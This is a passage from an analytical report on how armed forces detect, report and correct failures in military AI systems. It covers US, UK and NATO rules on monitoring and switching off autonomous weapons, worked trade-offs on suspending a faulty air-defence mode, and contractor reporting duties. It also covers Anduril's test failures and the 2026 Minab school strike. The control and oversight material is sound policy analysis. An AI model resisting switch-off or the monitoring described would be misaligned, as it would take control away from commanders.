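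The commander and the programme office may disagree, because she knows how badly her troops need the drones and the office knows more about the fault. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires combatant commanders, who lead the major US commands, to use such weapons in line with their design, testing and approval. A commander may therefore restrict a weapon's use further than the approval does, but should not override the approval's limits.

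### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 deals mainly with preventing unintended attacks. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. Operators also need clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

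Before units receive an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive also requires the reviewers to verify that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its data and the way troops use it. They must see proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Any change made after the first operational tests must be tested to make sure that critical safety features still work.

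The weapon goes back to the senior officials for a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive does not specify how much retraining makes an algorithm "substantially" different, so officials could argue for or against reviewing a retrained recogniser. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack by missiles or other equipment are exempt from senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

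Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, noticed that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide.

JSP 936 covers all of British defence, including office software, and its rule on suspension is more direct. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, it "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". Development or deployment must also stop safely if severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent. The document does not name the appropriate level, but its rules for approving new uses suggest that it depends on the risk. Under those rules, minor and moderate risks go to the organisation concerned, major ones to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones to a top civil servant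 or, exceptionally, a minister.

The UK Ministry of Defence also requires monitoring of the system's performance and surroundings, and tests of old and new behaviour after each update. A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major organisation must make sure these safeguards exist. All major organisations had appointed one by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. However, the cover note describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

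NATO's principle of governability, one of six principles for the responsible use of AI that the allies adopted in 2021, is much shorter. Forces should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Department of Defense adopted almost the same principle in 2020 and repeats it in the directive. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, includes a similar safeguard and calls for testing throughout a system's life. The declaration is not legally binding, so a government can disregard it without formally withdrawing.

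Some of these texts may already be out of date. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has replaced the 2023 version. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up this command, so responsibilities may also move. The British document is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists the November 2024 version as enacted in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and no later version seems to be public.

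### Being able to stop, and having to learn

An armed force could follow every rule about stopping a system and still repeat the same failure. In the ambulance case, the operator had a working cancel button and used it, which is all that governability requires of him, but the other 39 drones still have the fault.

Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to report an individual failure like this one. It does require the armed services to monitor their weapons and collect data after fielding. A good analyst might find the cancelled attack in that data, but only if the log records why the operator cancelled. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Hegseth cut sharply in 2025, is responsible for setting standards for the data. The mishap rules do require reports, but mostly only after injury or damage.

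JSP 936 does more to help people learn from failures. Anyone who wants to reuse a model must have enough information to understand the risk, and this should include the model's known errors and weaknesses. Defence organisations must also create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing an AI system's problems. But the document's sections on safety, use and assurance don't require a unit to report each failure by a deadline or to warn other users. Such duties may exist in the internal policies it refers to or in its second part. The public can't read the second part, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for British defence AI projects.

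Neither NATO's principle nor the Political Declaration calls for incident reporting. The White House memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, the work of checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do this work and directed no funding to it.

These gaps also make it hard to find out how often a recorded failure leads to a correction. To calculate that rate, an armed force would have to follow each report until someone had found the cause, made a change and checked that the change worked. Neither directive requires anyone to publish such a count. Nobody could have calculated the rate from the Pentagon's log of cyber incidents for the years that GAO audited, because its form had no field for the root cause. A fault can remain for years after people notice it, as Patriot's identification problem did, but the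 few famous accidents described earlier aren't enough to calculate a rate.

### Choosing a repair

Retraining the model, the obvious repair for a learning system, is slow, and several other measures are quicker. The times in the table are rough.

| Repair | Time | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert threshold | Minutes | The system misses more real targets |
| Narrow the permitted use | Hours | Crews lose the system in some conditions |
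| Return to an earlier version | Hours, if a copy exists | Old faults come back |
| Retrain the users | Days or weeks | The fault remains, and crews may reject correct alerts |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | New errors can appear elsewhere |

The alert threshold is the confidence above which the software alerts the crew to an object. Suppose 1,000 vehicles include 100 troop carriers. With a threshold of 70 percent, the software flags 90 of the carriers and 45 other vehicles. Raising the threshold to 85 percent cuts the false alerts to 12, but the software then finds only 78 carriers. The higher threshold also doesn't prevent mistakes made with high confidence. If the software classified the ambulance as a carrier with 91 percent confidence, it would still raise the alert.

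Narrowing the permitted use works well when testers know the conditions in which the system fails. JSP 936 suggests limits on place, time or function, such as a ban on automatic attacks at night. However, a crew has to remember the limit and recognise when it applies, which is harder at dusk than at midnight. Engineers can build some limits into the software, for example by disabling automatic attack below a certain light level.

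Testers and crews already know how an earlier version behaves, which is an advantage of returning to it. But the programme office probably replaced it for a reason. The older software might misidentify fewer ambulances but miss the enemy's new vehicles, or contain a security hole that the update closed. It may also run differently on newer equipment. The UK requires proof that an AI system still performs well after a major change to the system around it, such as a new processor, and the same check makes sense when an old model is installed on a new computer.

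Retraining users is sometimes the right response, for instance when a crew misreads a display that other crews read correctly. But it is a poor substitute for repairing a faulty model. A crew that has just been told the model mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier may begin to reject real troop carriers, and the crew that replaces it six months later may not have heard the warning.

Retraining the model can remove the fault itself, but it can also create new ones. Suppose, as a much simplified example, that the software gives a vehicle three points for a long object on its roof and two for the cab of a rocket launcher, and raises an alert at three or more. A tractor with a folded boom gets three points, which causes a false alert. An uncovered launcher gets five. A launcher whose cab is hidden under branches gets three, so the software still finds it.

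The supplier retrains the model on many pictures of tractors, which lowers the value of a long object from three points to two. The tractor now gets two points and no longer causes an alert. The uncovered launcher still gets four, but the launcher under branches now gets two, and the software misses it. If the test set contains no launchers under branches, the new version will look better in every way.

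In a real model, nobody can check such effects by hand. The extreme case is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material makes a model lose something it had learned. Suppliers can reduce the risk by retraining on a mix of old and new pictures. JSP 936 lists forgetting as one reason to test existing behaviour after an update, and it requires users to take part in testing after retraining. Those users might well want to test the model on launchers under branches.

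The quick and slow repairs can be combined. For the ambulance fault, the commander could ban automatic attacks at night immediately and tell crews why. The programme office could then check whether the earlier version did better with ambulances, while the supplier retrained the current one. The ban should stay in place after the new version arrives, until testers have results for ambulances at night, so that crews are not the first to test it.

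### When switching off also costs lives

JSP 936 requires a misbehaving system to come out of use, but this rule may be hard to follow during an attack, when suspending an air-defence system can lead to the deaths of the people it protects. Under JSP 936, ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with military needs, and the senior AI officer is responsible for ensuring that the risks are identified and managed, but the document gives no method for weighing them against those needs.

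Suppose ten enemy drones attack a base each day. The base's air defence stops 90 percent of them in automatic mode and 70 percent when the crew aims and fires by hand. Each drone that gets through kills 0.5 people on average. The automatic mode also has a fault that makes it shoot down 1 percent of friendly aircraft. Twenty friendly aircraft fly past each day with two people in each, so the fault kills 0.4 people a day on average.

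A middle option is to require the crew to make a radio check before the system fires. The delay lets 15 percent of the drones through, but the check prevents 90 percent of the mistakes. The table shows the expected deaths per day, assuming that crews firing by hand never hit friendly aircraft.

| | Ten enemy drones a day | Two enemy drones a day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the automatic mode on | 0.90 | 0.50 |
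| Require a radio check | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Switch the automatic mode off | 1.50 | 0.30 |

Switching the automatic mode off is the worst choice under heavy attack, even though the fault is serious, while leaving it on unchanged is the worst choice in a quieter week. The radio check is best in both cases, so a commander who considers only whether to switch the mode on or off would miss it. She also has to review the decision when the number of attacks changes, even if the software has not.

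If the radio check is impossible, whether to leave the system on depends on the failure rate. With ten attacks a day, leaving it on saves one person a day from enemy drones. The fault cancels this benefit if it brings down 2.5 percent of friendly aircraft, assuming 20 flights a day with two people on each (20 × 2 × 0.025 = 1). With two attacks a day, a rate of 0.5 percent is enough to cancel the benefit.

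The commander is unlikely to know the rate this precisely. Suppose the system has shot down one friendly aircraft in five days, or one in 100 flights. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so both break-even rates are well inside it. It would take several more shootdowns to narrow the range much, and she has to decide before the evidence can show whether the true rate is above or below either break-even rate.

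The calculation also gives every death equal weight, which a commander may have good reason not to do. If the fault endangered an airliner instead of military aircraft, she would have legal and moral reasons to accept more risk to her own troops. A single mistake could also kill hundreds of people, as it did in the Vincennes case, and a daily average does not show that possibility.

The argument against suspension is weaker for software that helps choose targets. Staff can usually go back to slower methods, and a planned strike on a building can often wait until the next day. Some delays do lead to deaths, for example when a rocket crew is about to fire on a town. But an officer who wants to keep using a faulty targeting tool should have to point to a specific case like this, because the fact that there is a war on could be used to justify keeping any system in use.

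An armed force can reduce the harm from suspending an AI system by practising manual methods before a war starts. In the example, manual firing stops 70 percent of the drones. If regular practice raised that to 85 percent, switching the system off under heavy attack would lead to 0.75 deaths a day, fewer than any other choice. The UK wants training to prepare crews for having to return to earlier ways of working. JSP 936 also allows the argument that an AI system is acceptable if its risk is no greater than that of the people or equipment it replaces.

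### Setting the limits in advance

One reason to set limits on failures before using a system is that a commander can hardly collect figures on friendly flights and manual firing while missiles are coming in. Newer systems act faster, which leaves even less time. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine suggests that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A person who only monitors such a system needs to know beforehand when to stop it, or engineers have to build the limit into the software.

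People are also likely to judge more fairly before a failure than after it. An official who championed a system has a reason to call its first mistake a one-off, and each mistake that passes without consequences can make the next seem more normal. In civil risk management, organisations normally decide what risk is acceptable at the planning stage and later compare the measured risks with those criteria, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. One of their examples of a safety goal is that no single failure should cause loss of life. An air-defence system can't meet that goal whether it is on or off, so a military standard has to state which risks to accept in order to reduce others.

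Existing rules seldom set numerical thresholds. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in civil public services, and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. JSP 936 similarly leaves these choices open by referring to "acceptable bounds". That is reasonable for a document that covers both missiles and office software, but someone then has to write down the bounds for each system. CNAS (2021) argued for agreed principles on using autonomous functions in armed conflict, partly to limit loss of control. Such principles would help officials choose thresholds, but officials would still have to set them.

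*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with US defence, proposes that programmes write down explicit claims about a system, collect evidence for each, and keep them up to date during operations. A programme office could also attach a limit to each claim. Suppose the claim is that the software mistakes at most one ambulance in 1,000 for a target. If the claim is true, the chance of three or more mistakes among the first 500 ambulances is at most about 1.4 percent. The office could therefore decide in advance that a third mistake within 500 suspends automatic attacks. It might well choose a stricter limit, because three mistakes could already have killed people.

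Fixed limits have disadvantages too. Nobody can foresee every kind of failure, and a rule about ambulances won't help if the software starts attacking haystacks. An enemy who learns the rule may provoke the three mistakes, perhaps by painting red crosses on troop carriers and letting a few be hit. Crews who depend on the system may avoid reporting the third mistake if they know that doing so will leave them without protection.

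These problems are reasons to keep the exact limits secret and to let a named commander override them. An override should require a written reason and expire soon, perhaps after 24 hours, so that somebody has to decide again. Crews should also know that the first response to a report will usually be a restriction, like the radio check, that leaves them with most of their protection. They would then have less reason to hide a mistake, although some would probably still keep quiet during a heavy attack.

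## What do contractors record and tell the armed forces?

A commander can restrict a faulty AI system on her own authority, but she usually needs the supplier's help to find out why it failed. The supplier needs to know what happened on the mission. Their contract largely determines how much evidence each must share with the other.

### Two halves of the evidence

The supplier built the model, so it has the training data, the older versions and the results of its own tests. It may also receive telemetry, which is data the equipment sends automatically, such as its position, battery level and software errors. The armed force knows what the crew was trying to do and what the object on the screen turned out to be.

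| Evidence | Usual holder | What the other side could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplier | See which conditions the model has hardly met |
| Old versions and lists of changes | Supplier | Work out which units have the fault |
| Results of failed tests | Supplier | Warn crews about weak spots |
| Telemetry | Either, depending on where the data go | Reconstruct the minutes before a failure |
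| Orders, place and conditions | Armed force | Reproduce the failure |
| What the target really was | Armed force | Tell right outputs from wrong ones |

To the supplier, a log entry that reads "rocket launcher, 91 percent" looks the same whether the object was a launcher or a tractor.

Either side can therefore know of a failure that the other doesn't know about, even when nobody has lied or been careless. Suppose a brigade advances and finds that 14 of the 60 "launchers" its recogniser had reported were farm machines. The brigade records this in a classified report that the supplier's engineers are not allowed to read, so the engineers train the next version on the same pictures. Or suppose the engineers discover, while testing for a foreign customer, that the recogniser misses vehicles in heavy rain. The brigade uses the same model, but its contract does not oblige the supplier to pass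 on another customer's results.

Sometimes neither the contractor's records nor the army's are enough to reveal a failure on their own. For example, a contractor's telemetry might show that the navigation software in a fleet of drones restarted 40 times in a month, for a few seconds each time, which the engineers consider harmless. The army might have lost six of the drones that month and blamed jamming for all of them. Only someone with both sets of records could discover that four of the six went down within a minute of a restart.

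### What a contract can settle

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report by Goussac and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the contract as one of the best chances to close such gaps. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for particular risks and failures. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to write explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards are difficult to add later. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and the documents that must come with a system.

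The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI also called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it remains unclear how this guidance works when officials have to buy quickly. Their evidence comes from public documents, a closed workshop, and interviews with officials and other experts, so it is better evidence of what contracts could include than of what signed contracts contain.

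The clauses in this table are invented, for a contract on a tank recogniser:

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Data and logs | The buyer may copy all inputs, outputs and logs from its missions and give them to its own testers. |
| Notification | The supplier reports any fault that could cause a wrong identification within 72 hours of noticing it, whichever customer's system it appeared in. |
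| Acceptance | The supplier hands over the results of every test of the delivered version, including failed ones. |
| Audit | The buyer's testers may inspect the training data and repeat any test. |
| Changes | The supplier installs no new version without written approval, and keeps every old one for ten years. |
| Liability | The limit on damages does not cover faults that the supplier knew about and did not report. |
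| Use | The buyer does not use the output to select targets without the supplier's consent. |

Without the clause on logs, an army might have to ask the supplier for records of the army's own missions. Suppliers have a reason to resist the clause, since detailed logs could help a competitor copy the model. The army may also be unwilling to send its logs to the supplier, because they show where its drones have been. In the farm machinery example, the brigade could remove the coordinates and dates and send only the pictures and their correct labels, which are most of what the engineers need.

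How well a duty to notify works depends on what triggers it. A supplier that has to report only faults that have caused harm can keep the rain problem secret until a crew misses a real launcher. If it has to report every wrong label, the programme office will receive thousands of reports and soon stop reading them. The invented clause is meant to avoid both problems by covering types of fault instead of single errors, though lawyers could still argue about when an engineer "noticed" one. The army should have a matching duty, since its crews see most of the errors.

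Whether the buyer pays depends on acceptance tests, so the contract should require the supplier to report every result. A supplier that can choose which results to report may pass by luck. Suppose a recogniser must find at least 90 of 100 tanks to pass, but its true detection rate is only 85 percent. It has about a 10 percent chance of passing any one test. If the supplier runs ten tests on different pictures and reports only the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 65 percent.

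A right to audit is of little use to an army that has nobody to carry out the audit. Goussac and Boulanin insist that governments cannot simply accept suppliers' assurances, and suggest that they keep their own experts or hire trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025 the British Ministry of Defence launched a pilot of its AI Model Arena, developed with the company Advai, which it can use to measure models against military benchmarks. According to *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Arena opened fully in March 2026. The firm thinks the Arena could expose some problems early but could not resolve what happens after a unit has connected a tool to other systems and come to rely on it.

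The clause on changes conflicts with how many software companies now work. Under "AI as a service", the supplier keeps the model on its own computers and updates it continuously, so the buyer never receives a finished product that it can test once and keep. Crews get repairs sooner, but the model that failed may no longer exist a few days later. Requiring approval for each version slows repairs. A reasonable compromise might let the supplier install urgent security fixes at once if it saves the old version and tells the buyer what it changed.

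### Who pays for silence?

Liability affects whether a supplier reports a fault. Suppose a repair would cost the supplier $5 million. If the supplier stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the fault causes a $100 million loss and investigators trace it to the supplier. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at $10 million, silence costs it $1 million on average, far less than the repair. With no cap, silence costs $10 million on average, so the repair is cheaper. This calculation leaves out damage to the supplier's reputation and most engineers' wish to avoid causing deaths.

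The US Navy also caps the liability of ship-repair contractors for major losses. GAO found that the Navy had not adjusted this cap since 2003. Inflation and costlier ships have therefore moved more of the risk to the government. The finding concerns shipyard fires, and the terms for AI may differ, but a cap on a software contract could become outdated in the same way.

Removing the cap entirely could drive small firms away or discourage the rest from putting their doubts in writing. The invented clause removes it only for suppliers that hide faults instead of reporting them. But a supplier that never tests its model in the rain won't know about the rain problem, so the clause works only if the contract also specifies which tests the supplier must run.

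### When the supplier limits the use

Makers of general-purpose AI often forbid certain uses of their products. Hogan Lovells illustrates the resulting disputes with a fictional British case about Raven Assist, a tool that sorts sensor data for analysts. The supplier's standard terms prohibit using it to select or guide lethal force. They also require audit logs and access controls, and let the supplier suspend the service if the customer breaks the limits.

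At first the analysts use the tool away from live operations. Later a contractor feeds the tool's output into another system, and the supplier learns that the output was one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer says a human made the decision, but the supplier replies that its restriction was meant to keep the tool away from such decisions. Hogan Lovells finds both positions understandable. It recommends technical controls, such as permissions and hard limits in the software, because a phrase like "no lethal targeting" is difficult to apply to a tool inside a larger system.

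Limits on use can also discourage units from reporting failures. The supplier probably tested Raven Assist for sorting data, so it would find reports of errors in drone tasking especially useful. But an officer who reports such an error also reveals that his unit has broken the terms, and the supplier might then switch the tool off, so he has a good reason not to report it. The supplier could still discover the use from audit logs, but only if it is allowed to read them, and a military customer may well refuse on grounds of secrecy. A contract could reduce the problem by promising that the supplier will not immediately suspend the tool over a reported error unless lives are at risk.

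### Anduril's failures in tests and in Ukraine

Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, makes drones, uncrewed aircraft and Lattice, the software that controls many of its machines. In November 2025 two news organisations published accounts of failures that, until then, mostly the company, its customers and the troops involved had known about.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* drew on an Air Force test summary from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A military plane released an Altius, a winged drone for surveillance and attack, to test whether it could take flight, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Soon afterwards a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters gives no cause for either crash.

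Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes at length a Wall Street Journal article about a Navy exercise in May 2025. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, but boats rejected their commands and idled, creating a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats stopped. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

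Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, which are small reconnaissance helicopters, early in the war, but they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. According to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost contact and failed to hit their targets.

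An updated helicopter, the Ghost X, then spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, in early 2025. The public saw this crash because somebody filmed it and an Army veteran posted the video on Instagram.

These cases are a mixture of AI failures and ordinary engineering problems:

| Case | Record or source behind the press report | Was it an AI failure? |
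|---|---|---|
| Altius, Florida | Air Force test summary | Unknown, since the cause is not public |
| Drone boats | Navy follow-up report | Probably, if Lattice's autonomy counts as AI |
| Ghost, Ukraine | Interviews | Partly: its planned routes relied on navigation signals that the enemy could jam |
| Altius, Ukraine | Not stated | Unclear: it depends on what the drone should have done without a radio link |
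| Ghost X, Germany | Video | Probably not: Anduril blamed a rotor |

According to razomua.media, the boats entered a fail-safe mode, and stopping may be what the designers wanted a boat to do when it received commands it couldn't accept. That would be sensible for a single boat on an empty sea. But more than a dozen boats drifting among other ships created a new danger, which testing one boat at a time would not have revealed.

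The public record classifies such cases inconsistently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories, and its entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* covers many copies of the Reuters article. The monitor labels the Yahoo! Finance copy a "hazard", because no harm had occurred, and the U.S. News & World Report copy an "incident", because the crashes had destroyed property. Anyone counting military AI incidents from these labels would get a different total depending on which copy they used.

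### What Anduril replied, and what followed

Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that the cases were "isolated examples" from hundreds of tests, and that failing in tests was natural and intentional. She said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. She also said everyone had trouble with jamming at the start of the war, and cited the Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, as evidence that the company had acted on the lessons. Anduril said it had also fixed the rotor problem.

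After Reuters asked for comment, Anduril published a blog post about testing problems with the Altius, the Ghost and Lattice. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* covers the company's reply, in which it acknowledged that it fails a lot and gave the example of a software fault in an Altius launch tube, which engineers fixed in time to fly again two days later. Buyers need this kind of detail, but the company disclosed it in response to journalists' questions and chose what to include.

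Customers kept buying from Anduril. On the day of the Air Force demonstration in Florida, the Pentagon announced a further Altius order worth up to $50 million. Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026) mentions a later US deal that could reach $20 billion. In August 2025, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter, during ground tests. The Air Force still took the Fury into the next phase of development in June 2026, along with a rival from General Atomics, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command's EOU Featured Multiple*. The buyers have seen more test results than the public has, so they may have good reason to be confident, but the contracts don't show that anyone has corrected the faults.

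Firms other than Anduril have had such problems too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and that, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it and ran over its deck. The boats came from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

An internal Army memo described security faults in a new command-and-control prototype and called the system "very high risk", according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025). Security reviews are meant to find such faults early, and the faults don't mean that the prototype has failed in use. But they also matter for failure records, because an intruder who can get into a system may be able to alter its logs, and the Army would then be investigating a failure with evidence it couldn't trust.

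### Is it a good sign when a system fails its tests?

Anduril's defence of test failures is partly right. A company that never fails is probably testing under easy conditions, and a drone that crashes on a Florida range does far less harm than one that crashes in combat. If buyers punished every failed test, suppliers would run gentler tests or keep quiet about the results. A column in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* suggests that if failing in tests is the biggest complaint against the firm, it is doing very well. Even Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter that has raised concerns about Anduril's incentives, accepts that a failed test does not disqualify a company.

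Critics object mainly to the gap between what Anduril claimed and what its systems did. Before the Florida crashes, Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine. Some insiders told WIRED that parts of the company had dysfunctional processes and unusual deadline pressure, while others saw the normal problems of a growing company. Anduril responded that the reporting relied heavily on former employees. Such sources may hold grudges, but few other people outside the company have seen the test results.

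The 2,000 flight hours are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If there had been no crashes in that time, the rule of thumb for failure-free tests would support a rate below about 1.5 crashes per 1,000 hours. But Prior gave no results, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius tests had failed. Hours may also be the wrong unit. The Air Force was testing the drone's release from a plane, and a drone that flies well for hours could still be unreliable in the seconds after release. If a typical flight lasts four hours, 2,000 hours include only 500 launches, and some of those were from the ground or from ships.

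It is harder to establish that failures already known from tests reached users. The Pentagon's $50 million order is weak evidence, because officials must have prepared it before that day's test, and the contract was partly for more testing. A British purchase may be better evidence. In March 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £30 million contract to send more Altius drones to Ukraine, although the SBU had stopped using them the year before. The ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had since expressed satisfaction with them. The Navy may have received a better version, or the drones may work better over the Black Sea than over land. Reuters does not report whether British officials had seen the SBU's results before they signed.

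The sailors' report on the drone boats is the most worrying of these records. The sailors had worked beside the boats that night, and they criticised the company's advice to the military as well as the software. An exercise with other ships nearby exposes people to dangers that a test on an empty range does not, so the crews needed to know beforehand what the supplier knew about Lattice's weak points. Whether a failed test is a useful lesson depends largely on whether the company tells the next users about it before they rely on the system. Ding argues for bringing users into development early, which would help here, but only if the developers also tell those users what has gone wrong.

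### The short route from Ukrainian units to makers

Ukraine has brought drone users and manufacturers into closer contact. Brave1, a state initiative launched in April 2023, connects the armed forces with technology companies and helps with operational tests. Military units can buy directly from its online market, which offers more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and ground robots. A unit that chooses its own supplier can also complain to that supplier directly or quickly switch to another.

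In the simplest case, an operator sends the maker a video of a drone that lost its target, and an engineer sends back new software. Prior described something similar at Anduril, where she said teams work beside users every day and send out updates in real time. This has advantages over a deficiency report that passes through several offices, because the engineer can ask about the weather while the operator still remembers it, and the operator soon finds out whether the fix works.

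Neither Reuters nor Goussac and Boulanin measure how quickly repairs usually arrive, but the Ghost's history suggests that some take months or longer. Anduril sent the original early in the war that began in February 2022, and the Ghost X reached the front in December 2023. The company says it had learned the relevant lessons earlier in 2023, so even counting from then, the repair probably took several months. Goussac and Boulanin note that an enemy can develop countermeasures within months that cancel out an advance in AI. A repair that takes that long may fix a problem that the enemy has already replaced with a new one.

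Market share in Ukraine is also weak evidence of reliability. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025) warns Western makers that 96 percent of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. Price and supply could explain much of that, since Ukraine wanted cheap drones in huge numbers. A maker that loses customers also doesn't learn why unless they tell it.

Direct contact has a drawback when nobody writes the faults down in a common form. The operator who sent the video gets new software, but a unit 100 kilometres away may go on losing drones to the same fault. If the engineer leaves the company, the company may lose the explanation. Another maker whose drones use the same navigation component will not hear about the fault.

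A single unit also sees too few cases to detect a pattern. Suppose a drone normally crashes on 2 percent of flights without being hit, and a bad update doubles this to 4 percent. A unit that makes 50 flights in a month will lose about two drones instead of one. But it had a 26 percent chance of losing two or more even with the old software, so its commander has little reason to suspect the update. Twenty such units make 1,000 flights and lose about 40 drones instead of 20. If the true rate were still 2 percent, a total that high would occur less than once in 10,000 months.

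An analyst could do this calculation only if all twenty units reported losses in the same way. Heavier jamming could also double the losses, so the analyst would want to compare units that had the new software with neighbouring units that still had the old version. Both comparisons need the same four entries: the software version, the number of flights, the number of losses and whether there was jamming. The drone's control software could fill in most of them.

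Ukraine has reasons to be wary of anything more elaborate. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation has said that it does not plan to propose regulation of AI in defence, because it wants rapid innovation, and crews under fire have little time for forms. The armed forces also restrict information about the effectiveness of weapons, and for that reason would not discuss Anduril's equipment with Reuters. Publishing loss rates would help Russia, but a restricted table shared only with the units and makers concerned would be much less risky. Britain could also have asked to see such a table before ordering more Altius drones.

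## What do the errors reported from the 2026 Iran war show?

The United States has also been secretive about two errors in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In one, missiles hit a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. In the other, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

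### The strike on Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. Their account, the fullest so far, appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

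The reported death tolls differ. The UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, the same figure UN and Iranian officials gave in March. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), dated 8 October, mentions a reported 175 dead, including 120 children. The two counts of children are close, so the tolls differ mainly in the number of adults.

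The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. The evidence that the site had changed use was not secret. Amnesty International examined satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base had appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

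The US target record still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

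The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the US relied on seven-year-old images. Their age can't fully explain the error, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall and probably the football pitch. Catching the error also required someone to examine the image closely enough to question why a naval base had play markings.

The officials described a rushed process. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, entered the site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours drawing up such lists, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

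The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Hegseth had also cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the strike. Such reviews were optional but had become routine in recent years.

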